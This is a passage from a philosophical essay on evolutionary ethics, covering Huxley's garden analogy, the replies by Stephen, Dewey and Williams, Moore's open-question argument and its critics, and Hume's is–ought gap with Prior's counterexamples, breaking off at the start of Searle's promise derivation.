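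Huxley (1894), in the Prolegomena to *Evolution and Ethics*, illustrates the idea with a garden. Outside his window in Sussex, grass, weeds and gorse had competed for thin soil for thousands of years. A few years earlier, someone had walled off a patch, cleared it and planted fruit, vegetables and flowers from other parts of the world. If the gardener left, animals would break in, native weeds would choke the other plants, and in a century or two little of the garden would remain except foundations.

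On the downs outside the garden, hundreds of plants compete for room enough for one, and those that suit the conditions survive. The gardener instead limits the number of plants, gives each enough space, and changes the conditions to suit the ones he wants. He can go on improving them after the struggle has stopped by keeping the varieties he likes and destroying the others, which is how people turned wild kale into cabbage.

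Huxley agrees that the gardener is as much a part of nature as the weeds, but he says the two are plainly antagonists. If anyone thinks this is illogical, Huxley is "sorry for logic". There is no contradiction, because parts of the same process can work against each other. In a footnote, he gives the example of a man trying to break a piece of string, who pulls one arm against the other though both draw their strength from the same body.

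Once Huxley concedes that ethics is itself part of the cosmic process, he can claim only that one part of that process resists another. But the concession makes his logical claim easier to see. If the gardener and the weeds are equally natural, the rule "follow nature" doesn't settle whether to pull the weeds up.

Huxley also limits his claim that the struggle for existence works against ethics. He thinks families whose members cooperated for longer had an advantage over others, and that orderly, loyal tribes outlasted disorderly ones. Sympathy grew into conscience partly in this way. So the struggle between groups may favor ethical conduct while the struggle within them works against it. Huxley warns that people can carry self-restraint too far. If we treated every robber as we would like to be treated in his place, we would never punish anyone, and a gardener who treated slugs that way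 would soon lose the garden.

Huxley then asks whether a ruler could manage human beings as a gardener manages plants. He imagines a colony in a place like eighteenth-century Tasmania, with an administrator as far above the colonists as they are above their cattle. The administrator would exterminate or drive out the native inhabitants and end competition among the settlers. But the settlers would multiply, and he would have to destroy the surplus, starting with the sick and the weak. Huxley rejects this because nobody could look at a hundred children and pick out the future good citizens, and because people who got used to such killing would lose the sympathy that holds society together. He thinks we should improve people's living conditions and leave their breeding alone.

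Huxley's colony example is more troubling than he seems to notice. He describes the extermination of the native inhabitants as a step in the administrator's method, without condemning it. Like the garden, the colony is a work of art opposed to the state of nature, so opposing nature doesn't guarantee a good result any more than following it does. Whether the result is good depends on the administrator's aims.

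### Stephen and the vigor of the race

The critic Leslie Stephen replied within three months, arguing in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893) that cooperation has always been part of the struggle. Wolves that ate all the sheep would starve. A bird that deserts her nest escapes many dangers, but if every bird did so the species would not outlast a generation. In his view, human morality begins when people want others to be happy, and do for that reason what animals do by instinct. Stephen admits that this is a new principle but regards it as a development of the old process, because peace that once held only within a family now holds among millions of people in a modern state.

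This is a good reply to Huxley's statement that ethics opposes the struggle in all respects, and the Prolegomena concedes much of it. But it doesn't answer his point that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. The bird's devotion to her eggs evolved, and so did the cuckoo's habit of leaving hers in other birds' nests. Stephen says that moral terms don't properly apply to the struggle for existence, and that morality serves "to humanise the struggle". Seth thought this came very close to Huxley's position, because anyone who humanizes the struggle acts against its leading features.

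Near the end, though, Stephen asks how any quality that weakens "the vitality of the race" can properly be called moral, and says he would reject any rule of conduct that did so. He concludes that charity is immoral if it fosters a "degraded class". He states the point about vitality as a test that every moral quality must pass, which makes it a bridge premise. Otherwise it could be an ordinary point about consequences, since a feebler population may suffer more.

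Suppose an island people could double their numbers and strength by killing everyone who fell seriously ill. Refusing would leave their race weaker than it might have been, so by Stephen's test it couldn't be moral. Stephen would probably say that the killing would destroy the trust that strong societies need. Perhaps it would, but he couldn't know whether the killing was wrong until he saw its effect on their numbers and strength. The test also affects how he thinks about real cases. He calls the methods by which Europeans displaced Native Americans detestable, but he treats the displacement as inevitable and asks whether twenty million "civilised whites" aren't better than a million of the people who were there before.

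### Dewey's reply

The American philosopher John Dewey gave the fullest answer five years after the lecture, in *Evolution and Ethics* (Dewey, 1898). He agrees with Huxley that moral life is a constant effort and that a neglected garden goes to weeds. But he argues that the gardener uses one part of nature to control another, rather than opposing nature itself. Apple trees may be foreign to that patch of Sussex, but they and the sunlight and moisture they need are part of the wider human environment.

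Dewey then turns to Huxley's contrast in the lecture between the ethically best people and those who are fittest "in respect of the whole of the conditions". He grants that the fittest for a limited part of the environment need not be the best. But the conditions of human life now include society, with its habits, demands and ideals, so a man whose tiger's temper would suit a jungle is unfit for a town. Judged by all the conditions, Dewey thinks, the fittest are the best, and "the unfit is practically the anti-social".

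Dewey uses an imaginary speech to answer the common view that the survival of the fittest would mean the destruction of the weak. An early tribe is considering whether to kill its sick and old members to do better against its enemies. Its leader tells the tribe to keep everyone alive, arguing that caring for the helpless will be a burden now but will teach the tribe to plan ahead and save. It will also bind the members together so closely that no tribe without such loyalty can withstand them.

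Dewey also reinterprets the struggle itself. Courage, patience and self-sacrifice draw on the same animal energy as aggression, so our inherited impulses are neither sins nor virtues until we train them. They feel like enemies when they suit conditions that have passed. The first animals to live on land had to change their relation to water, but it would have been foolish to conclude that they must fight it. He thinks that our highest ideals may become obstacles in the same way millions of years from now.

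He also believes that selection continues in human society. Public opinion and education encourage some kinds of acts and discourage others within a single lifetime, which he regards as a quicker way to get the result that natural selection gets by killing off whole lines of descent. Human beings are new in that they foresee and deliberate, whereas animals varied by chance. He concludes that the cosmic process has "come to consciousness in man", an idea Julian Huxley later adopted.

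Dewey is right that a gardener uses one part of nature to control another, though T. H. Huxley had already admitted that the gardener belongs to nature. Ivy does this too when it uses a tree to reach the light, and it may kill the tree. To say that the gardener's use of nature is better than the ivy's, we have to appeal to what the garden is for.

Dewey's claim about fitness seems to make the best people simply the ones who survive. Seth had already pointed out that if survival is the only standard, and new conditions stripped human beings of their moral qualities one by one, we would have to call each loss an improvement. Dewey would reply that such people would be antisocial and so unfit. But he also says that our only standard of the best is whatever maintains the existing conditions "in their integrity", and those conditions may be terrible.

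In a society built on slavery, the habits, demands and ideals all include slavery. An efficient overseer fits them well, while an abolitionist threatens them and is antisocial by local standards. Dewey says that conditions change and that we must judge fitness partly by the changes to come, so the abolitionist may be fit for the society of fifty years later. But then whether she is right depends on whether she wins. If slavery had lasted another thousand years, the overseer would have been the fitter the whole time.

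Dewey might say instead that the society's ideals already condemn slavery, as the ideals of many slaveholding societies arguably did, and that the abolitionist is helping the society live up to them. This defends her much better, but it depends on choosing some of the society's ideals as the ones worth keeping, and the overseer could choose others. Either "the whole of the conditions" means everything that happens to exist, in which case the best are those who survive in it, or it means the conditions as they ought to be, in which case we must know what is good before we can say who is fit.

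I don't think Dewey held that survival is the standard. He says that caring for the weak "would pay in the struggle for existence as well as be morally commendable", and "as well as" would be redundant if survival value and moral worth were the same thing. Elsewhere he judges impulses by the aims that intelligence sets for them. On this reading, he is an ethical naturalist who finds values in human needs and purposes, and his view doesn't need a cosmic or evolutionary trend to justify them.

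### Williams's harsher version

Stephen and Dewey were both more optimistic about nature than Huxley, while the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams was more pessimistic. Williams opened a 1988 reappraisal of the lecture in the journal *Zygon* by arguing, as Goslee summarizes him, that Huxley had not gone far enough. Williams thought we should call the cosmic process immoral, whereas Huxley's description of nature as indifferent suggests only that the process is amoral.

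Williams had argued in the 1960s that natural selection rarely produces traits because they are good for a group or species. It mostly favors traits that help individuals leave copies of their genes, even at the expense of other members of their species. If so, Stephen was wrong to explain so much animal behavior by the needs of the race, and the struggle between tribes, on which Huxley partly relied, may have contributed less to morality than he thought. Biologists still argue about how much competition between human groups mattered.

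Stephen had objected to calling even a wolf ruthless, because a wolf doesn't know what the sheep feels. Selection has no intentions either, so Williams's charge that it is immoral makes more sense as a judgment about its results, namely that it regularly produces behavior we would condemn in a person who understood what they were doing. That is a stronger form of Huxley's empirical claim, and like Huxley's it presupposes a moral standard that selection didn't supply. We couldn't get such a standard by condemning whatever selection favors, because selection also favored parents who loved their children.

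## Moore's open-question argument and the attacks on it

Huxley and Williams both judged nature by a moral standard that nature had not supplied. An evolutionist could answer that there is no such standard, because "good" means "more evolved", and anyone who calls the results of evolution bad is misusing the word. G. E. Moore argued against definitions of this kind in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). This is his best-known argument, and philosophers now call it the open-question argument.

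### Horses, yellow and good

Moore wanted to know what the word "good" stands for, not how people use it, and by a definition he meant an account of the parts that make a thing up. We can define a horse in this sense by listing its head, heart, liver and four legs and saying how they are arranged. But nobody can explain yellow to a person who has never seen it, because yellow has no parts to list. A physicist can say which light vibrations make us see yellow, but those vibrations are not what we see, and we would never have discovered them if we hadn't first noticed the color. Moore thought goodness was simple in the same way, so his answer to the question of what good is was that "good is good, and that is the end of the matter".

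Moore thought people could still say which things are good. He distinguished good from "the good", by which he meant everything that is good, and he hoped to define the good. He believed that some sentence like "Intelligence is good and intelligence alone is good" was true, perhaps with something else in place of intelligence. Good things might also all share some other property, just as yellow things all send out light of a certain kind. Moore objected to philosophers who found such a property and claimed it was goodness itself.

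White (1963), in *Toward Reunion in Philosophy*, points out that Moore used the name "naturalistic fallacy" for two mistakes. One is the false belief that goodness is the same property as, say, pleasantness. The other is inferring that belief from the fact that all good things are pleasant and all pleasant things are good. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but these are different properties. So even if a biologist proved that all good things are more evolved and all more evolved things are good, it would not follow that being good is the same property as being more evolved.

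### The argument in steps

Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, sets out the argument with the premises Moore left unstated. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

1. For any natural property N, "Are N things good?" is an open question: a person can understand every word in it and still not know the answer.
2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this by reflecting.
3. So "good" does not mean N.
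4. The meaning of a word is the property it stands for, so words with different meanings stand for different properties.
5. So goodness is not the property N.

"Are bachelors unmarried?" is a closed question, because anyone who doubts the answer hasn't learned the word "bachelor", while "Are bachelors lonely?" is open. A question can be open in this sense and still have an obvious answer. Nearly everyone agrees that severe pain is bad, but not because the word "pain" is defined that way. So when Moore calls a question open, he doesn't imply that the answer is no.

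Moore's own example was the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". If a smoker craves a cigarette but wishes he craved a walk instead, the proposal implies that the walk is good. Moore replied that we can still ask whether it is good to have that wish, and that this is not the same as asking whether the wish is itself something we desire to desire. Pigden traces the proposal to Bertrand Russell, who put it to the Apostles, a secret Cambridge discussion society, in 1897.

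We can run the same test on the properties that trends are supposed to favor. For Spencer, a thing is more evolved when its parts are more varied and more closely coordinated. A secret police force with forty specialized departments is more evolved, in this sense, than a village constable. We can agree about that and still ask whether it is better, which must be a different question because we have already agreed that it is more evolved.

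"More complex" gives the same result, and we don't have to decide how to measure complexity to see this. A ten-thousand-page tax code is more complex than a fifty-page one by almost any measure. Someone who thinks the longer code is worse may be wrong about taxes, but he understands what "more complex" and "worse" mean.

"More intelligent" is a harder case, because most people think intelligence is good and would find it odd to doubt that. But suppose a swindler becomes cleverer and cheats more people. Some people will say that his new intelligence is a bad thing, and others that it is a good thing he uses badly. Both groups understand the words "good" and "intelligent", so the meanings of the words don't settle which group is right, and anyone who thinks intelligence is always good has to argue for it.

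### Why a definition gives no reason to act

Pigden thinks Moore had another argument, taken from Sidgwick, that readers often confuse with the open-question argument. Pigden calls it the Barren Tautology Argument, and Russell summarized it in a review of Moore's book. Evolutionists tell us to prefer the more evolved of two things because it is better. But if "better" means "more evolved", they have said only that the more evolved is more evolved, which gives nobody a reason to do anything.

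Moore also thought that such definitions make moral disagreement impossible. If one person defines a triangle as a circle and another defines it as a straight line, neither can prove the other wrong, since each is right by their own definition. If one evolutionist defines "good" as "more complex" and another as "more intelligent", they cannot really disagree about whether a simple, intelligent animal is better than a complex, unintelligent one. They can only compare definitions, or ask which one most people use. Moore found it absurd to tell people how to live based on how most people use a word.

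The Barren Tautology Argument applies only to people who say that "X things are good" is true by definition and also offer it as a reason to promote X. That may be fewer people than Moore realized. It does not apply to Russell, who was trying to explain what goodness is, not urging anyone to produce more of what we desire to desire. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, accordingly took Moore to have exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists without disproving naturalism.

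Most defenders of trend-derived values want us to promote what the trend favors, so the argument applies to them if they rely on a definition. They could avoid it by giving another reason to follow the trend, for instance that people who resist it will suffer. Hobbes could similarly say that doing right means obeying the sovereign, and rely on fear of punishment to make us obey. But if avoiding suffering is the reason to follow the trend, the value no longer rests on the trend alone.

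Moore wrote that exposing the fallacy in Bentham removes a bad reason for believing that the greatest happiness is the proper end of action, but doesn't refute that claim. He also worried that people who think they have a definition of "good" stop looking for reasons and tell their critics that the word's meaning settles the matter.

### Why "naturalistic" is a misleading name

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore also attributes the naturalistic fallacy to philosophers who did not identify goodness with any natural property. Sinclair (2019), in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics*, lists the Stoics, Kant, Spinoza and the Victorian idealist T. H. Green among them, because Moore thought they defined "good" by reference to a reality beyond the senses. The open-question argument applies in the same way to theological definitions. If "good" meant "commanded by God", believers who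 praise God for commanding what is good would be praising him for commanding what he commands. Moore used one name for both kinds of mistake for convenience and said he did not care about the name. He said that defining pleasure as the sensation of red would be the same fallacy.

Moore was also inconsistent about what the fallacy was. Sinclair finds three accounts in *Principia Ethica*: thinking that good can be defined, identifying good with any other property, and identifying good with a natural or metaphysical property. In an unfinished preface to a second edition, Moore later called his treatment of the subject "a mass of confusions", but still thought there was something true and important in it.

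Moore's argument is broad enough to cover defenders of trends who talk about the will or purpose of the universe, though they might think this exempts them from an argument about natural properties. "The universe intends this, but is it good?" is as open a question as "This is more evolved, but is it good?"

### Three harmless uses of evolution

In *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore reserves the name "Evolutionistic Ethics" for the view that the course of evolution is by itself a sufficient reason for us to follow it. He contrasts it with three views that involve no fallacy, and argues that evolution has little importance for ethics under any of them.

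Evolution may in fact have been progress, but that is already an ethical judgment, and it doesn't tell us which particular changes were improvements. Human beings differ from their remote ancestors in having language, and also in having difficult childbirth. A person who thinks evolution has been progress on the whole can't infer that difficult childbirth is an improvement. To find out which changes were improvements, she has to judge whether each one is good, which is ordinary ethics.

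Evolution might also be a criterion of the good, a sign that goes along with it. Moore doubted this, partly because we would need to know what is good before we could check the sign. He also thought there were several different goods, the greatest being personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty. If so, a complicated set of facts about evolution would have to match a complicated set of facts about value, and it would be surprising if they matched well.

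Finally, evolution may show us what we can attain and how. Moore fully accepts this. A plant breeder needs genetics to know whether she can get a wheat that resists rust and still makes good bread, but she doesn't learn from genetics that people should have bread.

Moore suspected that evolutionary ethics persuades people through two confusions. They respect evolution because they mistake it for a law of nature, like gravity, when by Moore's distinction it is only a temporary historical process. And although obeying a law of nature is not admirable in itself, they respect such laws partly because they imagine that this desirable process is one of them.

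Moore overstates his case when he says we do not have "the smallest reason" to believe that evolution will continue as it has. A process that has run for billions of years gives us some reason to expect more of it. But he is right that the process is not a law. His complaint would not apply to someone who starts from a real law, such as the second law of thermodynamics, though that person would still have to explain why a law of nature deserves our respect.

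### Whether Moore begged the question

The American philosopher William Frankena published the best-known early criticism in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939). Treating two properties as one is a mistake only if there really are two. A hedonist who says that goodness is pleasantness believes there is one property with two names, so accusing him of confusing two properties assumes what Moore was supposed to prove. The motto of Moore's book, "Everything is what it is, and not another thing", doesn't help him, because if goodness is pleasantness, it is still what it is.

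Frankena thought that the mistake Moore had in mind, if it was one, was defining one property as another, which has nothing special to do with nature or ethics. He proposed calling it the definist fallacy. The new name makes it easier to see that a critic must show that the two properties are different before claiming that a fallacy has occurred.

The first premise of Moore's open-question argument may already assume its conclusion. Sinclair observes that this depends on what "open" means. If a question is open when the meanings of its words don't settle the answer, a hedonist will deny that "Is pleasure good?" is open, and Moore can't use its openness against him. If a question is open when we can easily imagine a dispute about it, the hedonist must agree that this one is. But then Moore has only a presumption in his favor, because the hedonist may say that people dispute the question out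 of confusion.

Frankena returned to the subject in *Some Arguments for Non-Naturalism about Intrinsic Value*. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad had argued that goodness was almost certainly not a natural property, partly because no definition of it in natural terms was at all plausible. Frankena replied that a number of able philosophers had found such definitions plausible. He concluded that Broad was not giving an argument, and that such disputes must in the end rest on inspection, in which each of us considers what we have in mind when we call something good. When he did this, he found he could be a naturalist about intrinsic value, though he was still inclined to think that rightness and obligation were not natural.

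I think Frankena is right that Moore has no quick proof, but this helps a hedonist more than it helps someone who derives values from evolutionary trends. Many people have concluded after careful reflection that "good" means something like "pleasant" or "desired", but it is much harder to find anyone who has concluded that it means "more evolved". Even Spencer, as Moore reads him, did not settle on this view.

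### The paradox of analysis

Moore's argument also assumes that if two expressions mean the same, we can see that they do. This leads to a puzzle that C. H. Langford published in 1942. A correct analysis of a concept means the same as the concept, so on Moore's assumption everyone who understands the words can already see that the analysis is true. It follows that no analysis can be both correct and informative. Moore spent much of his career analyzing concepts, and Pigden remarks that the assumption, if true, would have undermined that work.

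The assumption seems false. A child can use the word "circle" correctly for years before learning that a circle is the set of points in a plane at the same distance from a center, and this definition teaches her something about a word she already understood.

Moore made the opposite mistake in the book when he defined "ought" in terms of "good", so that "You ought to do this" meant "This will produce the most good possible". Russell pointed out that the definition fails Moore's own test, because "We ought to do what produces the most good" would then mean only that what produces the most good produces the most good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore soon agreed. So someone who had thought about these words for years could still be wrong about which of them mean the same thing.

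Defenders of Moore reply that a good analysis comes to seem obvious after we accept it. Someone who understands the definition of a circle can no longer imagine a circle whose points lie at different distances from its center. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross and others thought that nothing like this happens with "good". Someone may be convinced that only pleasure is good, and think about it for forty years, without ever feeling that "Pleasure is good" means only that pleasure is pleasure.

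Pigden proposes a weaker version of the argument that doesn't require our concepts to be transparent to us:

1. Some competent speakers can see that, as far as the words go, a thing could be X without being good.
2. This is evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that "X" and "good" have different meanings.
3. So "good" probably does not mean X.

He applies it to the philosopher David Lewis's view, which is like Russell's and holds that a thing is valuable if we would desire to desire it under ideal conditions. Science fiction often shows human beings through the eyes of aliens, as a greedy species spreading through the galaxy "like a noxious slime". A reader of such a story can suppose for a moment that it would be good if humanity died out, but even ideal human beings would hardly desire this. So we can imagine something good that no ideal human being would desire to desire, which is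 some evidence against Lewis's view.

This version has to take definitions one at a time, and it will be stronger against some than others. It is very strong against "more evolved," because people can easily suppose, as in the cases of Huxley's lichens and Moore's cooling earth, that what is more evolved is not better. Nobody who hears about the lichens thinks that Huxley has contradicted himself.

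Later philosophers such as R. M. Hare gave a different explanation of why Moore's question stays open. They thought that calling a thing good is partly favoring it or committing oneself to pursuing it, and that no description of a thing does this. On their view, "good" may not name a property at all. If they are right, the question of whether more evolved things are good will stay open however much biologists learn about them.

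### Water and H2O

Since the 1970s, the most influential objection has been that Moore did not distinguish concepts from properties. People understood the word "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew about hydrogen, and to them "Is water H2O?" would have been an open question, even though water is H2O. So two expressions with different meanings can stand for the same property, and even if "good" means something different from "pleasant", goodness might still turn out to be pleasantness.

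This leaves Moore with a conclusion about the meaning of the word "good" but not about the property of goodness. *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy* describes a consensus that his argument fails against naturalism in general, though philosophers often accept it against naturalists who rely on definitions.

The philosophers known as the Cornell realists, including Richard Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon, developed the comparison with water into a theory of ethics. They hold that goodness is a natural property, or a cluster of them, which we learn about through moral reasoning and experience without having a definition of it. Boyd explains how the word "good" comes to stand for that property by saying that the property regulates our use of the word. Pekka Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* quotes Boyd's account, which is roughly that a word refers to a property if causes tend, over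 time, to make what people say with the word more nearly true of the property. Boyd applies this to changes in moral opinion. On his account, people who defended slavery or the divine right of kings were mistaken about goodness, partly because self-interest and other biases distorted their views, and later reasoning corrected some of the mistakes.

Some philosophers reply that "value is not like water". Derek Parfit argued that the concept of water has a gap. Water is whatever explains the behavior of the stuff in lakes and rivers, and chemists filled the gap when they found that H2O explains it. Parfit thought the concept of goodness has no such gap for a discovery to fill, because to be good is just to be good, not to have whatever property plays a certain explanatory role. A Cornell realist would reply that goodness does have such a role, for example in explaining why people flourish in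 some societies and not in others.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised the best-known objection to Boyd. They adapted a thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's about Twin Earth, a distant planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes, which the inhabitants call "water", has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Most people agree that their word "water" refers to XYZ and ours to H2O. If one of them says "Water is XYZ" and one of us says "Water is not XYZ", we are not disagreeing.

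Now imagine a Moral Twin Earth, whose people use "good" as we do to praise, to advise and to decide what to do. Suppose that on Earth the use of the word follows what produces the most happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it follows what a person could will everyone to do. An Earthling says that it would be good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a Twin Earthling says that it would not. Horgan and Timmons argue as follows:

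1. On Boyd's theory, "good" refers to whatever property regulates its use.
2. Different properties regulate its use on the two planets.
3. So the Earthling and the Twin Earthling are talking about different things, and both may be right.
4. But they plainly disagree.
5. So Boyd's theory is wrong about "good".

Väyrynen replies that critics have overlooked part of Boyd's theory, which requires that a property cause our use of a word and that we be able to learn more about that property. If the two planets would agree after enough unbiased reasoning, they were talking about the same thing all along, and Boyd can say so. If they would never agree, at least one of them must have started with badly mistaken beliefs, reasoned by unreliable methods, or used the word for some other purpose. In that case, Väyrynen thinks, it is no longer clear that they are talking about the same thing. This seems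 less convincing to me, because two thoughtful societies that argued for a thousand years about killing one person to save many, and still didn't agree, would appear to have a real disagreement.

Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, deny that people who disagree must mean the same thing by their words. In their view, whether two people disagree depends on their attitudes, not on what they say. If one person wants to hang a prisoner and another wants to free him, they are in conflict even if they describe the case in incompatible vocabularies. Horgan and Timmons have continued to defend the intuitions behind their argument, including in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. The debate is unresolved, as is the wider one about Moore's argument.

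Boyd's dispute with Horgan and Timmons offers little help to a defender of trends, whichever side is right. Suppose people on another planet called things good in proportion to their complexity, and praised, taught and legislated accordingly. If Horgan and Timmons are right, "good" does not refer to complexity even there, because we could visit and disagree with the inhabitants about whether elaborate tortures are better than quick ones. If Boyd is right, "good" might refer to complexity on that planet, but to show that it does here, a defender of trends would have to establish that our own use of the word follows complexity too.

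### What evidence would look like

Moore's argument, in Pigden's weaker version, is good evidence that "good" does not mean "favored by evolution", "more complex" or "more intelligent". It does not rule out goodness turning out to be one of these properties, as water turned out to be H2O, but that would have to be discovered. Chemists discovered the nature of water by taking samples that everyone called water, finding that nearly all of them had the same structure, and using that structure to explain why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does. They did not infer it from the abundance of hydrogen in the world. Their findings also entitled them to correct people who had called some other clear liquid water.

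Someone who derives values from trends would have to do something similar. They would start with things nearly everyone calls good, such as friendship, honesty and relief from pain, and show that these have the property the trend favors, while the things we call bad mostly lack it. They would also have to show that the property explains our judgments, so that if the trend had favored something else or changed direction, our judgments about what is good would eventually have changed too.

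The best evidence of this kind concerns natural selection, which very probably shaped our moral feelings. Parents who loved their children left more descendants, and we think it good to love one's children. But selection can shape a feeling without being what the feeling is about. It probably gave us a taste for sugar because sugar was a scarce source of energy, yet "sweet" does not refer to whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, since saccharin is sweet and has no calories. Similarly, many people think it good that couples can choose to have fewer children, though this leaves them with fewer descendants.

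Complexity is no better a guide to what is good. A quiet night's sleep is good, and a well-organized massacre is terrible despite being far more complicated. Intelligence is a somewhat better guide, since we value it and much that comes from it. But we also think it good to relieve a baby's pain, and not because it will make the baby more intelligent.

Spencer's kind of evolution may have the strongest claim to be identical with goodness. Over several centuries, many people have come to approve of peaceful cooperation among larger and larger groups, and Spencer thought conduct was evolving in that direction. If moral opinion has followed the growth of coordinated societies, that is some evidence that coordination and goodness are linked. To learn whether they are identical, we have to look at cases where a more coordinated society seems worse. A tyranny may coordinate the work of millions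 of people in thousands of specialized jobs, yet most of us think it worse than a loose collection of free villages. Someone who held that goodness is what Spencer called evolution would have to persuade us that we are wrong about the tyranny, and pointing out that it is more evolved would not do that.

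## Why the is–ought gap is a different objection

Suppose someone discovered that goodness is the same property as being more evolved, much as chemists discovered that water is H2O. They still couldn't prove from the facts of evolution, by logic alone, that anyone ought to do anything. This is the is–ought gap, which people trace to David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*, published more than 160 years before Moore's book. Many writers treat Hume's objection and Moore's as one and call both "the naturalistic fallacy", but an argument can avoid either one and still be open to the other.

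### Hume's complaint

Hume writes that every moral system he has met begins with ordinary reasoning, such as proofs that God exists or observations about human affairs. Then, suddenly, every sentence contains "ought" or "ought not" instead of "is" or "is not". Readers hardly notice the change, but Hume thinks it matters a great deal because "ought" expresses a new relation. He asks for a reason to accept that this relation can be deduced from others that are entirely different from it, which seems to him "altogether inconceivable".

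Hume adds that a little attention to this point would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality". Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, explains why Hume expected this. The orthodox view at the time was that people could prove moral truths from self-evident axioms, as they prove theorems. Hume believed he had already shown that no interesting moral claim is self-evident. But a moralist might still hope to prove moral claims from self-evident claims of another kind, as Hobbes, Spinoza and Locke had suggested, and Hume meant the passage to rule that out.

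Hume barely argues for his principle because his readers already accepted it. Logicians of the time taught that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that is not in the premises. By that rule, an argument with "ought" in its conclusion but not in its premises is invalid. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, gives a theological example. "I ought to do this" does not follow from "God commands me to do this" unless we add "If God commands me to do something, I ought to do it". That is a moral principle, and someone who thought God was a tyrant could reject it. An argument from "evolution favors this" to "I ought to do this" is missing the same kind of premise.

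### Inference and identity

Hume's thesis is about which conclusions follow from which premises, while Moore's is about what goodness is. Pigden explains the difference with the argument "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife." It looks valid, but logic alone does not make it so, because "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form. The argument about Fritz works because of what "bachelor" means, and it becomes strictly valid if we add the premise that no bachelor has a wife.

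Pigden thinks Hume was claiming only that logic alone can't take us from "is" to "ought". Hume wasn't claiming that moral words are indefinable, since he himself defined virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation". He thought it was a plain matter of fact which qualities do this, so he was an ethical naturalist, and Moore would have accused him of the naturalistic fallacy. Pigden calls it "simply a mistake" to think that Hume and Moore were saying the same thing, though textbooks and encyclopedias often say they were.

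The gap can exist even if goodness is a natural property. Pigden, in *Naturalism*, compares "ought" with "hedgehog". Logic alone won't take us to a conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that never use the word, even if those premises describe the same animal under its scientific name, *Erinaceus europaeus*. That doesn't place hedgehogs outside nature. In the same way, "This is good" might not follow logically from "This is pleasant" even if goodness were nothing but pleasantness.

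A true definition of "good" in natural terms would let us infer that something is good from natural facts about it. If "good" meant "pleasant", we could get from "This is pleasant" to "This is good" as easily as from "Fritz is a bachelor" to "Fritz has no wife". Hume's gap would strictly remain, because the definition would be an extra premise containing "good", but it would no longer trouble anybody. Moore's claim that goodness is a distinct property would not by itself block the inference. Being scarlet is a different property from being red, yet we can infer that a scarlet coat is red. To block the inference, Moore also needs the claim that no link of meaning connects "good" with natural words.

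So a defender of trends may be open to one objection and not the other. An evolutionist who says that "good" means "more evolved" can answer Hume by stating the definition, but then has to deal with Moore's question of whether more evolved things are good. An evolutionist who argues from "Societies are becoming more peaceful" to "We ought to be peaceful" without defining "good" has left out a premise, as Hume would object, but has made no claim about what goodness is for Moore to attack.

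### Prior's tea drinkers

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's principle in a book in 1949 and attacked it in an article in 1960. His best-known counterexample is this:

1. Tea is a common drink in England.
2. So either tea is a common drink in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The argument is valid, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. We might want to say that the conclusion isn't really a moral claim, but then Prior has another argument ready:

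1. Tea is not a common drink in England.
2. Either tea is a common drink in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
3. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This conclusion is certainly moral, and if the "either/or" sentence is not moral, neither premise is. So however we classify that sentence, one of the two arguments seems to reach a moral conclusion from non-moral premises.

Pigden's repair starts from the fact that the shorter argument stays valid if we replace "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" in its conclusion with "All New Zealanders are hedgehogs". He calls a term vacuous in a conclusion if we can replace it there with any other term of the same grammatical type and the argument stays valid. He proves that any non-logical term that appears in a valid argument's conclusion but not in its premises is vacuous. The longer argument doesn't break this rule. It becomes invalid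 if we change only its conclusion to "All New Zealanders are hedgehogs", so its "ought" is not vacuous and must have come from a premise. Hume's principle then becomes that a valid argument can't have a non-vacuous "ought" in its conclusion unless its premises contain an "ought".

This proof assumes that "ought" is an ordinary word like "hedgehog", but some logicians treat it as a logical word like "or" or "not". The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has proved a version that covers their view. Roughly, if a conclusion containing "we ought to smite the godless" followed from the facts by logic alone, the same conclusion with "godly" in place of "godless" would follow too, so we couldn't use the "ought" to decide what to do.

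The philosopher Stephen Maitzen objects that Pigden and Schurz let the same sentence count as moral in one argument and not in another. He thinks this begs the question, since anyone can rule out counterexamples by reclassifying them. In a review of the logician Gillian Russell's 2023 book *Barriers to Entailment*, Pigden (2025) describes a way of identifying moral sentences that depends less on the argument they appear in. Russell asks whether a sentence could change from true to false if we changed only what counts as ideal. Tea-drinking would still be common in England whatever people ought to do, but "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" could change. She proves that purely descriptive premises never entail a sentence that could change in this way, unless the premises guarantee that it stays true whatever the ideals are. Prior's shorter argument falls under this exception. Maitzen could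 object to the exception too, but it seems reasonable, because an "ought" that stays true whatever morality requires can't guide anybody.

Russell proves similar results for other kinds of sentence. No set of claims about particular things entails a truly general one, and no set of claims about the past entails one about the future. Pigden points out that nobody takes this to show that claims about the future aren't factual. By the same reasoning, the is–ought gap is no evidence that moral claims merely express feelings, though many philosophers have thought it was.

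Her results also show that a trend argument usually has two gaps, one from past to future and one from "is" to "ought". "Brains have been growing for millions of years, so they will go on growing" isn't logically valid, and a forecaster has to add that conditions will stay much the same. We can check that assumption by waiting, but if brains do go on growing, we won't learn from that whether they ought to.

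### Searle's promise

In 1964 the philosopher John Searle published a derivation that starts from a plain fact about what somebody said:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I promise to pay you five dollars."
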